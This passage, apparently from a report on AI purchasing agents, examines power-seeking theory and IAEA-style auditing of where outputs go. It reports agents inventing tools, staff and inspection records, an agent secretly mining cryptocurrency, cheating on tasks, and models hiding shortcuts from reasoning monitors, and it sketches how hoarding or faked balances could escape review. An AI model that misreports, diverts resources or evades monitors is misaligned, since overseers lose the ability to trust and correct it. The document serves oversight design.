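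That guarantees that staying running is best for only about half of goals. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised this to at least three-quarters for a small example in which the agent can settle in any of three running states. They add that in the video game Pac-Man, which offers far more ways to stay alive, perhaps only one goal in a million makes it best to die immediately.

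The theorem applies only if the world is finite, the agent sees all of it, and its policy is optimal. One of the two sets of options must also contain a copy of the other. The main results about shutdown further assume that the agent maximises its average reward over the long run. "Most goals" means most rearrangements, each counted equally, although designers are far more likely to choose some goals than others. No factory meets all these conditions, but Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

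The theorem covers keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but not accumulating resources, which is the bigger gap for a question about supply chains. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, so nobody can use their proof to show that a purchasing agent will hoard copper. They also give an example of a world in which gaining power is a detour for most goals.

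### Useful to have, but costly to get

Gallow accepts that some of these things would be useful to have, but denies that an agent is therefore likely to pursue them. He writes that being a billionaire might help him with his aims, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and might fail anyway. A system whose only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to collect resources on the way.

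To test Bostrom's thesis, Gallow imagines an agent whose goals are drawn at random, so that no outcome is favored and the value of each outcome is independent of the others. Given any two complete plans, this agent is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one involves acquiring many resources. Gallow finds that the agent leans towards plans that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present goals, and towards actions that give it more choices later, but he finds no general tendency to acquire resources.

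But comparing plans in pairs can hide a tendency. Suppose a system has eleven possible plans, each equally likely to be the best, and ten of them begin with buying a machine tool. In any pair, each plan is equally likely to be the better one, but the chance that the best plan overall begins with the purchase is ten in eleven. Gallow's own finding about later choices relies on the same kind of counting. He would still point out that new technology can make results harder to predict, which counts against buying it, so which consideration is stronger depends on the decision.

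The tendency to favour actions that keep later choices open probably matters a good deal in purchasing, because holding on to inputs leaves the system with more options than delivering goods does. It can use cash, copper and spare servers for many different plans, but it can't use a cooling unit that is already in a customer's building for any of them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions whether we can learn anything about trained agents by counting goals. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could rob her, blackmail her or murder her. The number of bad options hardly makes a decent person more likely to choose one, because that person's values were not drawn at random. Thorstad also imagines replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, under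 most goals the agent would then do best to go there and stay. If a sophisticated agent would treat counting sheep as much the same as being off, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

Turner and colleagues partly concede the point about training, since designers usually try to specify a good goal, but they say it may be hard to find a goal that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

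Thorstad argues against the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which is a much larger claim than the one at issue here. A purchasing system can do harm with far less power. If it spent a third of a factory's output on itself, the owners and customers would suffer even though humanity was in no danger. Thorstad also reports asking GPT-4o, now an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence that AI systems won't misread a goal so crudely, but an answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how a system would handle thousands of orders over a year.

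A more basic difficulty is that the argument depends on what it means to "promote" a goal. Nate Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* finds that the main philosophical accounts of promotion don't support the dangerous conclusion.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis that they do. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a larger range of outcomes, and proves that agents with random goals tend to choose power in this sense. But he also proves that no such measure can rank every pair of situations. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable will value the power to prevent the few it doesn't, while one that finds few acceptable will value the power to bring those about. Predicting which situation an agent will choose therefore sometimes requires knowing something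 about its goals.

Tarsney thinks the prediction that agents will seek power is strongest for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and weak for agents with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and can leave the agent worse off. A purchasing agent in an ordinary company is in the weaker case, partly because other people check it. If it needs a signature for a new server, an attempt to overbuy may fail and draw attention. If it can approve its own servers, that risk disappears. So the theory is a reason to keep review in place, even if it doesn't show that an unreviewed agent would misbehave.

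Tarsney adds that one person can have power without reducing anyone else's. Friends who will each accept any pizza topping can all have complete power over the pizza. A factory's output is different because a cooling unit used for the system's own servers can't also go to a customer.

### A plant that keeps a tenth of its output

Holding back some output to grow is often good business, which makes harmful own use hard to recognise. Take a plant that delivers 1,000 cooling units a week. Its AI system starts to keep 10% of output for expansion, trading the units for new machines, and this raises capacity by 0.5% a week. After t weeks the plant delivers

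900 × 1.005ᵗ units a week

Deliveries drop to 900 units a week at once and pass 1,000 after about 22 weeks. By then customers have received about 1,125 fewer units than they would have without the expansion. Total deliveries catch up after about 43 weeks, and from then on customers are better off. After a year the plant delivers 1,166 units a week.

Suppose a second plant does exactly the same for 22 weeks. It then holds deliveries at 1,000, keeps investing 10% of output in expansion, and uses the rest for the system's own servers.

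| Weeks since the change | Total output of either plant | First plant: delivered | First plant: own use | Second plant: delivered | Second plant: own use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 900 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,051 | 946 | 105 | 946 | 105 |
| 22 | 1,116 | 1,004 | 112 | 1,000 | 116 |
| 52 | 1,296 | 1,166 | 130 | 1,000 | 296 |
| 104 | 1,680 | 1,512 | 168 | 1,000 | 680 |

After two years the second plant uses 40% of its output on itself, and its customers never get back the 1,125 units. Yet its total output matches the first plant's every week. The invented company's directors receive only the total output figure, so they could not tell the two plants apart, even if the second system never lied to them.

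Reporting own use separately would show the difference, but only after week 22. Until then the two plants have identical records, and a reviewer can't tell from them whether a system intends to deliver the gain. A reviewer who approves the expansion in week 1 therefore has to check again later, using a separate figure for own use each time. Measuring own use reliably is another problem.

A system could also hold back goods while aiming only to serve customers. Suppose the plant's growth is proportional to the output it keeps, and keeping all of it raises capacity by 5% a week. Each unit kept then adds 0.05 units a week, so replacing it takes 20 weeks. To maximise deliveries over one year, the system should deliver nothing for 32 weeks, then ship about 4,765 units a week for the remaining 20. It would deliver about 95,300 units in total, compared with 52,000 if it shipped its initial 1,000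 units a week all year.

The arithmetic shows how a reasonable target can favour extreme accumulation when nothing limits it, although no real factory could grow almost fivefold in 32 weeks, and its customers would leave before then. If the target always covers the next 52 weeks, the system never delivers any goods, because more than 20 weeks always remain and investing always looks better than delivering.

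### What agents have done so far

Andon Labs looked for power-seeking among the agents that ran its vending machines in 2025. Other AI models read the agents' messages for signs of trouble, and each agent received a daily message prompting it to reflect on its goals. The agents could also write notes that they were told nobody else would see, but the company monitored them.

It found that the agents sought growth only in the ways a business normally would, by entering new markets and finding more customers. None refused maintenance or shutdown, and none tried to collect sensitive information from customers. In one deployment, two agents handled daily operations under a third that acted as chief executive. Over several months, neither subordinate tried to overrule or bypass it. The chief executive sometimes wrote about its "empire", but did not act on this.

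This is reassuring about those agents, but they ran their businesses badly. One agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1, and none made a meaningful profit. An agent that gives its stock away is not optimising hard for any target a company would set, so the fact that it didn't hoard is weak evidence about whether a more capable agent would.

Andon Labs found false reports. An agent running on GPT-5 described a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts that did not exist, and supplied its name and technical details when staff asked. It didn't admit that it had made the tool up, even after staff warned that they might replace it or shut it down. Another agent invented a four-person pricing team and gave its members names. Andon Labs thinks that nearly all such cases came from a tendency to please customers, not from a plan to gain control. Whatever the motive, false reports would be a problem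 for a company that relied on an agent's own account of where its units went.

Other researchers have tested whether agents could acquire resources if they tried. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on tasks an AI system would need to complete to copy itself, including obtaining money and computing power. The models could set up rented cloud servers but struggled with identity checks, and the researchers judged that they posed no credible threat of copying themselves at the time. The tests did not measure whether an agent would do this unprompted, and the models are now well over a year old.

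*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the Alibaba team that built a coding agent called ROME, reports that during training the agent diverted some of its assigned processors to mining cryptocurrency without being told to. The team learned of this from security alerts. The incident shows that an agent can use computing power for a purpose nobody chose, and that a check outside the agent can reveal it. A single incident in training doesn't show that the agent had a lasting plan to accumulate money.

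Agents also break rules in ways that have nothing to do with resources. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security start-up Gray Swan measured how often they cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Cheating on a test is different from hoarding parts, and ordinary purchasing may offer fewer temptations. Still, the rates differ so much that a company can't infer much about its own agent from another model's good conduct.

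The evidence that deployed agents hoard spontaneously is weak. There is much stronger evidence that agents sometimes misreport or break rules, and either behavior would make hoarding harder to notice if it occurred.

### When many automated firms supply one another

A company could stop its own system from hoarding and still contribute to a slower version of the problem. Andrew Critch, one of Turner's co-authors, describes this slower version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells several stories of disaster with no single person or machine to blame.

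In the story of the "production web", companies automate their management because automated firms work faster and win business from the others. Firms that make materials, machines and electricity do the same and increasingly trade among themselves. Eventually they form a network that can run without inputs from any outside company. People find it hard to follow what the network is producing, or for whom, and by the time they object, they depend on it too much to stop it. Competition to produce is enough to keep the process going, even if no firm aims to take over.

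Individual firms' own-use figures would not show this. Suppose the invented company sells 30% of its cooling units to a data centre, the data centre sells 30% of its computing to a copper mine, and the mine sells 30% of its copper back to the company. All three can truthfully report these as sales to customers and record no own use, yet 30% of what they make goes into running one another. If that share rose to 80%, each firm could still report strong sales, even though only 20% of its output reached anyone else.

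Firms normally trade with each other, and much of any economy's output is goods that other businesses use. The size of that share matters only if the network stops producing enough of what people need.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the concern from companies to governments and culture. It argues that these institutions serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, consumers, taxpayers and citizens. If AI takes over more of those roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to human needs. The changes can reinforce one another, for example when automated industries use their wealth to influence the laws that govern them. As in Critch's story, this can happen without any AI system setting out to seize power.

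Owners, prices and law all make it harder for automated firms to stop serving people. These firms still have shareholders, who can demand dividends, replace the management or sell the business. A firm that serves its shareholders well can be just as automated and efficient as one that doesn't, so competition alone doesn't explain why the proceeds would stop reaching people. Those people will spend their money on food and housing, which gives other firms a reason to supply them. Courts can enforce contracts, and governments can tax the firms or break them up. At present these constraints are strong. For example, Andon Labs can close its café whenever it likes, even though an AI agent orders the supplies.

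A firm that reinvests everything can grow faster than one that pays dividends, so firms that keep postponing dividends may come to own more of the supply network. Shareholders might accept this for years because the value of their shares keeps rising, much as a plant's directors would welcome its growing output. People who own no shares depend instead on wages, which automation may reduce, and on governments that are willing and able to tax the firms.

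Critch's story is therefore much less likely if owners and governments can still stop an expansion they dislike. To stop it, they need to notice it while the firms still depend on them, and examining one company's accounts at a time may not reveal it.

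## How can outsiders find out where the outputs go?

Suppose 300 cooling units leave one of the invented company's plants and no customer reports receiving them. An outside reviewer may not know why the system moved the units, or where they are now. There may also be no record of who ordered the move, when, and for how many units.

Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A system can sincerely say it sent the units to a hospital even though the driver stole them on the way. The shipment record can be complete but false. A reviewer can find all 300 units in a warehouse without learning why they are there.

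### Whereabouts without reasons

Reviewers can trace an AI system's goods without understanding its reasoning, so tracing doesn't have to wait for the extensive research that understanding would require. For more than fifty years, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have traced nuclear material without knowing anyone's reasons, to check that countries don't divert civilian uranium and plutonium to weapons.

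The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) sets the terms for these inspections. Inspectors look for material diverted to weapons or "for purposes unknown", so they don't have to show what anyone wanted it for. Their technical conclusion is the amount of material they can't account for in a given area over a given period, with the limits of accuracy for that amount.

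A reviewer at the invented company could work the same way. They could find the 300 units by counting the stock on the shelves and calling customers, without needing an explanation from the system.

A reviewer can judge past deliveries without knowing the system's reasons, but has a harder time judging a stockpile that nobody has used yet. Units in the sixth warehouse could be a reserve for a large order or the start of a new server room, and by the time a reviewer finds out which on a second visit, the server room may be running.

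### What the system's own account is worth

Asking the system, the easiest way to learn all of this, can produce a detailed but false answer, as the vending-machine trials described earlier show. The agent that made up a tool for filling Amazon carts also made up a safeguard for it. According to Andon Labs, the agent said that the tool stopped at the final page so that a person had to click, and that this kept card payments under the finance department's oversight.

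The agent with the imaginary pricing team also described a review process. It claimed that at least two team members contributed to every price change and that the process was documented and regularly audited. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not make up real names, but it then chose four names. Anyone who relied on this account would have concluded that the company already had internal checks on prices.

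In another case, a staff member asked for the latest monthly safety inspection report on a vending machine. No such report existed, but the agent gave an inspection date, a list of findings that included a repaired hinge, and a link to a file. It also claimed to have emailed the document, which it had no way of doing.

The AI models that monitored Andon Labs' agents in real time saw only a small window of messages and often couldn't verify an agent's statements. A second AI model reading the same messages therefore adds little unless it can also check facts elsewhere, such as the list of tools the agent actually has.

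Outsiders who ask for a record may also get a description instead. About two weeks into the trial at Andon Market, the San Francisco gift shop, someone on the forum Hacker News asked for logs showing which decisions people had made and which the AI had made. Luna, in *On Running a Real Business*, answered by describing its week. It said it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, some art consignment deals and changes to the staff schedule, all without prior human approval. Readers can't check this description, though it may well be true. A log would have given the time, amount and approver for each order.

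Many AI models also write out their reasoning before they act, but how useful that text is to a reviewer depends partly on how the developer trained the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

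Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about as frequent as before, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the first run.

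If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Similarly, a company that trained its purchasing system not to write about keeping units for its own servers might find that the system still kept them and reviewers got less warning.

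Explanations still have some use. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the finished model's reasoning is readable by default. The model can often get past a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has an incentive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. Planning purchases for four plants is probably a hard task, so a system that hid its reasoning might also make worse purchases.

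The system's explanations also help a reviewer decide what to check. If the system reports that the 300 units are in the sixth warehouse because a customer's building isn't ready, the reviewer can count one shelf and phone one customer instead of searching six warehouses. Even a false explanation can help, because it gives the reviewer a specific claim to disprove. For example, anyone who tried to open the vending agent's inspection report would have quickly found that something was wrong.

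The IAEA's guide for governments on providing information describes countries' own declarations as the basis for the agency's verification. Nuclear inspectors then take their own measurements to check whether the declarations are right.

However, a reviewer who only follows leads will miss whatever the system leaves out, such as a shipment it never mentions. The reviewer also needs a way to notice missing goods without a lead.

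### The material balance

Nuclear inspectors track where material goes with a material balance, which compares what entered an area with what left it and what remains. They draw a boundary around all or part of a plant, measure everything that crosses it, and count the stock inside at the start and end of each period.

The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*, a glossary entry, gives the standard equation. The opening stock plus all increases minus all decreases is the book inventory, or what ought to be there. Subtracting what people actually find gives the amount unaccounted for. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, uses the same subtraction and calls the result an inventory difference. For a factory, it helps to separate the kinds of decrease:

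unaccounted quantity = opening stock + receipts − deliveries − recorded losses and own use − closing stock

The table applies this to one month's copper at an invented plant. Deliveries include the copper inside finished products. The standard error is the typical size of the measurement error in each figure.

| | Tonnes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200 | 3 |
| Receipts | + 1,000 | 9 |
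| Deliveries | − 930 | 6 |
| Recorded losses and own use | − 40 | 3 |
| Closing stock | − 190 | 3 |
| Unaccounted for | 40 | 12 |

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the reviewer adds their squares and takes the square root: √(9 + 81 + 36 + 9 + 9) = 12 tonnes. The 40 missing tonnes are 3.3 standard errors (40 ÷ 12). If no copper were really missing, measurement error alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 2,000 months.

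That is a strong reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the system took the copper. Workers may have thrown away scrap without weighing it, or a clerk may have mistyped a delivery. The standard error doesn't cover clerical mistakes, so the reviewer should look for those first.

According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, a balance of goods that people can count one by one should come to exactly zero, and any other result calls for investigation. The invented company's cooling units should therefore balance exactly. Its copper may not, because the plant cuts and melts it and every weighing has some error.

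The glossary also lists how accurately nuclear plants should be able to close their balances, based on experience from the 1970s. The expected error is 0.3% for a plant making uranium fuel and 1% for one reprocessing plutonium, but 4% for a separate scrap store and 25% for a waste store. The copper plant's 12 tonnes are 1.2% of its receipts, which may be optimistic for a factory with ordinary scales. The nuclear figures also suggest that a loss would be hardest to see in the scrap and waste.

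A loss of a given size is also harder to detect at a larger plant. If a plant ten times larger had the same percentage errors, its standard error would be 120 tonnes, and a loss of 40 tonnes would not stand out. Drawing smaller boundaries, for example around each workshop, would help, though each boundary adds transfers to weigh.

### Small losses over many months

A system or a thief could take less each time. A loss of 10 tonnes in a month is only 0.8 standard errors, so nobody would investigate it. The IAEA calls this gradual removal "protracted diversion", and its inspectors look for it by adding up the balances over several periods.

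After a year, 120 tonnes are missing. If the monthly errors are independent, the standard error grows only with the square root of the number of months, to 12 × √12 = 41.6 tonnes, so the gap is about 2.9 standard errors. In practice it would be about 3.1, because each month's closing count is also the next month's opening count, and errors in those counts cancel out over the year.

The reviewer still has to decide how large a gap should trigger an investigation. With a threshold of two standard errors, the yearly test would detect this diversion about 81% of the time, but it would raise a false alarm in about one of every 44 years without diversion. With a threshold of three, false alarms would fall to about one in 740 such years, but the test would detect the diversion only about 45% of the time. A company could reasonably choose the lower threshold if an investigation means a recount and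 a few phone calls, and the higher one if it means stopping production.

The yearly test depends heavily on the errors being independent. If a scale is off by the same amount in the same direction every month, repeating the measurement doesn't reduce the error. If the whole monthly error were of this kind, the yearly standard error would be 144 tonnes, and outsiders would learn no more from a year's data than from a month's.

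If a plant receives 1,000 tonnes of copper a month and its incoming scale reads 1% too high, the plant will appear to lose 120 tonnes a year even when no copper is missing. If the scale reads 1% too low, it hides a real loss of the same size. Someone from outside therefore has to test the scales against known weights, and the AI system should not be able to adjust the scales.

The IAEA also decides in advance how much missing material matters and how soon inspectors need to know. For plutonium, the amount is 8 kilograms, which is about the point at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. It estimates that a country could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days, but would need 3 to 12 months starting from low-enriched uranium. Inspectors plan their visits around these times.

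The invented company could use the same reasoning to decide what to count most often. A system can put a spare server to work the day it arrives, while a tonne of copper needs weeks of manufacturing before it adds any capacity. So the company might count its servers every week and its copper every month, even if the copper is worth more.

### How someone could fake a balance

A balance is reliable only if its figures are accurate. In the copper example, someone could hide the 40 missing tonnes by raising recorded losses and own use from 40 tonnes to 80, which would bring the balance to zero. The IAEA's glossary warns about entries like this, because anyone who can write off material without a check can make a balance show whatever result they want.

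For this reason, the system should not be the only source for the line on losses and own use. Staff can weigh the scrap. Own use should have a separate line, since a company may tolerate 40 tonnes of scrap but object to 40 tonnes of copper going into new server rooms.

The glossary describes several other ways of hiding a loss, and most of them would work in a factory:

- An operator can record shipments that never happened or leave out some of the goods that arrived. The books then balance, and the reviewer has to ask customers and suppliers for their own figures.
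- An operator can borrow material from another site until the inspectors have left. A system that runs six warehouses could do this easily if the reviewer counted one warehouse a day, so the reviewer should count all six on the same day or seal each one after counting it.
- An operator can replace missing items with dummies. A cooling unit's box still looks full with a cheaper part inside, so the reviewer has to open some of the boxes.

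All of this can happen without an AI system having hostile plans. A human manager who wants to hide a bad month can do the same, and an agent that tends to produce the answer people want might enter a plausible loss figure just because the form has a field for one.

### Records that other people make

Reviewers can protect a balance against false entries by getting its figures from people and instruments the system doesn't control. The order is the best place to start, because every purchase has one.

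*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a layer of software between an agent and its tools. Important requests pass through this layer, which blocks any the agent isn't permitted to make. The layer also writes the audit log, so the log doesn't depend on the agent's own description of its actions. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype of some of the core mechanisms.

Once the layer exists, recording each entry takes almost no extra work. An entry is good evidence that the system ordered 5,000 fans at a certain time, which would have answered the Hacker News question about Luna, but it isn't evidence that the fans arrived. The layer also misses any order placed outside it, such as when the system asks a staff member to phone a supplier.

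A signed receipt fills the first of these gaps. Someone who didn't place the order counts the goods at the gate and signs for them, a rule accountants call separation of duties. The reviewer can then compare the supplier's figure with the receiver's. In the IAEA's example, a drum of uranium that should hold 100 kilograms holds 95. One such difference may be a weighing error, but if the differences are repeatedly in the same direction, something is probably wrong.

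The main burden is staff time. If the invented company receives 500 deliveries a month and each count takes ten minutes, the counts take 83 hours a month, or about half of one person's job. The company can save some of this time by weighing cheap screws instead of counting them, while still checking circuit boards one by one.

Deliveries to customers are harder to check because the goods have left. The reviewer can ask customers what they received, but doesn't need to ask all of them. The IAEA uses a formula for the number of items to check:

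n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the total number of items, D is the number of false items the inspector wants to be able to catch, and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. The formula assumes that checking a false item always reveals that it is false.

Suppose the invented company sends its 40,000 units a month in 2,000 shipments of 20. The system keeps 900 units for its servers and records them as 45 deliveries that never took place. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false delivery, the reviewer needs to check 2,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/45)), or 129 shipments. If each check is a ten-minute call, that takes about 22 hours a month. If only five shipments (100 units) were false, the reviewer would need to check 902 for the same chance of finding one. Sampling therefore takes much more work to find small diversions than large ones. If some shipments are much larger than others, the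 reviewer should check all of the largest, since one false entry there could hide hundreds of units.

The reviewer has to choose the sample and find the customers' phone numbers independently, because a system that supplies the contact details could also arrange who answers. An email signed with a customer's name is not enough, since someone else could have written it. An agent at Andon Labs made the mistake of trusting a name. The company's agents could see only the names of people on the messaging service Slack, so some users copied an employee's profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The sale fell through only because a person still had to complete the purchase.

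### Meters, seals and end-use statements

Computing is harder to trace than copper because it can't be physically counted, but it uses electricity. If the system installed 20 extra server racks that each drew 10 kilowatts, they would use 144,000 kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month. The electricity company's meter, which the system can't adjust, would record the increase.

Separate meters for the server rooms would make the increase easier to see, since the plants' machines also use a lot of power. They cost money to install but little to read. They measure only electricity, so a reviewer couldn't tell whether the servers spent a busy month planning deliveries or doing something else. They also miss any computing the system rents from a cloud provider. To find that, the reviewer needs the company's payment records from the bank.

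Seals can reduce the work of counting. The IAEA puts them on containers that its inspectors have already checked, and some of its electronic seals log every opening and closing. As long as the seal is intact, the inspectors may not have to measure the contents again. If it is broken, they measure to find out whether anything was removed, since a worker may have broken it by accident. The invented company could seal its reserve of circuit boards, which would make it harder for the system to use the boards for servers unnoticed.

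The IAEA also shares some equipment with the operators it inspects, under written arrangements that protect its independence. A company and its auditor could also split the cost of a meter, if the auditor could verify that nobody had changed the readings.

A reviewer can learn little from receipts, confirmations and meters about what customers do with the goods. An end-use statement is a buyer's signed declaration of what it will use the goods for and whether it plans to resell them. Governments often ask for these statements before allowing exports of sensitive goods.

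These statements would be most useful for an automated company when firms supply one another in a circle, because sales figures don't reveal the circle. If the invented company sells cooling units to a data centre and rents computing from it to run the purchasing system, only the data centre can tell the reviewer that some of the units cool the computers running that system.

An end-use statement records a promise that the company or a court can hold the buyer to, but it doesn't prove that the promise is true. Even an honest wholesaler may not know who the final user will be. The form is cheap, but visiting buyers to check it is expensive, and some customers may prefer a supplier that doesn't ask for one. It therefore makes sense to ask for statements only from the largest buyers and those that also sell something to the company, and to visit a few of them.

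### Protecting trade secrets

Companies have good reasons not to show outsiders everything. A customer list or the design of a new cooling unit is valuable to a competitor. The same concern applies to the nuclear agreements, because reactor and fuel companies also compete with one another.

Under the 1972 text, the IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs and must protect any commercial secrets it learns. If a country considers a design especially sensitive, inspectors can study it on site without taking a copy away. The IAEA may publish summarised figures about the material only if the countries concerned agree.

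An auditor of the invented company could work under similar terms. The auditor would read the customer list at the company's office, choose the sample, make the calls and report only how many deliveries the customers confirmed. The directors and any outside authority would also get the figures for the company's own use and the unaccounted quantity, but they wouldn't need any customer's name. The customers would learn only that an auditor was checking a delivery they already knew about.

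The IAEA's glossary describes another way to inspect secret manufacturing steps. A country can ask inspectors to draw a separate boundary around the step and measure what goes in and comes out, without watching what happens inside. If the invented company has a secret way of joining copper pipes, the auditor could weigh the copper going into that workshop and the finished parts and scrap coming out.

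A boundary like this could also hide what the company uses itself. If the company put its server rooms inside the secret workshop, the auditor would see cooling units go in but would have to take the company's word for what happened to them. The server rooms therefore need their own boundary and meter, and the auditor should be able to count the equipment in them even if the company keeps its software secret.

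## Do reviewers catch bad decisions?

A reviewer makes purchasing safer only if the bad orders they stop would have done more harm than the delays they cause to good orders. Companies often assume this is true whenever a person has to click "approve". Anthropic tested that assumption on users of Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software, which by default used to ask for permission before each command.

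Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that the check let through, so adding a tester behind the check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

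Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing approval requests with its own automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. A buyer who knows the suppliers and is responsible for the budget might do much better. Still, the test shows that asking people for approval doesn't ensure that they check anything.

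### Too many requests and too little time

The testers became less careful as they reviewed more requests. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is called approval fatigue.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A more telling figure is that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people think harder about one plan than about the many steps that carry it out.

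A purchasing department would face the same problem. If the invented company's system sent a buyer 100 orders a day, spending five minutes on each would take more than eight hours. One-minute checks would take under two hours in total, but a minute isn't long enough to phone a supplier or ask what the parts are for.

Reviewers are also under pressure not to cause delays. There is little direct evidence of how this affects purchasing, but programmers often remove the delay. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. A buyer usually can't switch off the approval step, but can sign without reading. The invented company might encourage this, since it counts the days its plants lose waiting for approval but not the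 bad orders its buyers refuse.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let an AI agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while highly experienced users did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, though the figures don't show how many mistakes they missed.

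### What a weak approver costs

A low catch rate can still be worth paying for if the mistakes are expensive enough. The average gain from reviewing an order is

gain = p × c × L − (1 − p) × f × W − T

Here p is the share of orders that are bad, c is the share of bad orders that the reviewer catches, and L is the loss from a bad order. f is the share of good orders that the reviewer stops, W is the cost of stopping a good order, and T is the cost of each check in wages and waiting.

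Suppose 1% of the invented company's orders are bad and each loses $5,000. Suppose also that the buyer wrongly stops 1% of the good orders, at a cost of $500 each, and that every check costs $4. Review then saves money only if the buyer catches at least 18% of the bad orders. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, the company would lose about $2 on each order it reviewed. At a 60% catch rate, it would gain about $21 per order. If a bad order lost $50,000 instead, review would be worthwhile even at a 5% catch rate.

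Few companies know what share of bad orders their reviewers catch. They could estimate it by planting some bad orders among the real ones, as Anthropic did with commands. But *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, points out that planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are. Companies would also need to check a sample of approved orders for mistakes that nobody planted.

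### Deference to the machine

A reviewer with plenty of time may still accept a wrong answer because a computer suggested it. Psychologists call this automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

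That experiment is several years old, and its false suggestions were much more frequent than a hospital would tolerate. It also doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 healthcare workers in which wrong AI advice made participants less accurate than they were without it, though correct advice helped them a great deal. The article also notes that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and that adding an explanation sometimes increases their trust in a wrong one. A buyer can compare the price of a fan with last month's invoice in seconds, but would find it much harder to dispute a forecast that the plants need four months of copper.

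Reviewers also check less carefully when they believe errors are rare. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, the reviewers, who appear to have been AI models, checked drafts of which 30% contained errors. When the researchers told them the true rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews. When the researchers told them it was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none. They spent 21 fewer minutes checking each draft, but this led to an average of 135 minutes of later repairs. Telling a company's buyers that the purchasing system is almost always right may have the same effect.

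*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied decisions closer to purchasing. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of travel and email. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or refuse every action. In a second group, an AI check allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. The table gives the share of requests that participants approved.

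| Unrequested action | Asked about every action | Asked after an AI check referred it | Asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
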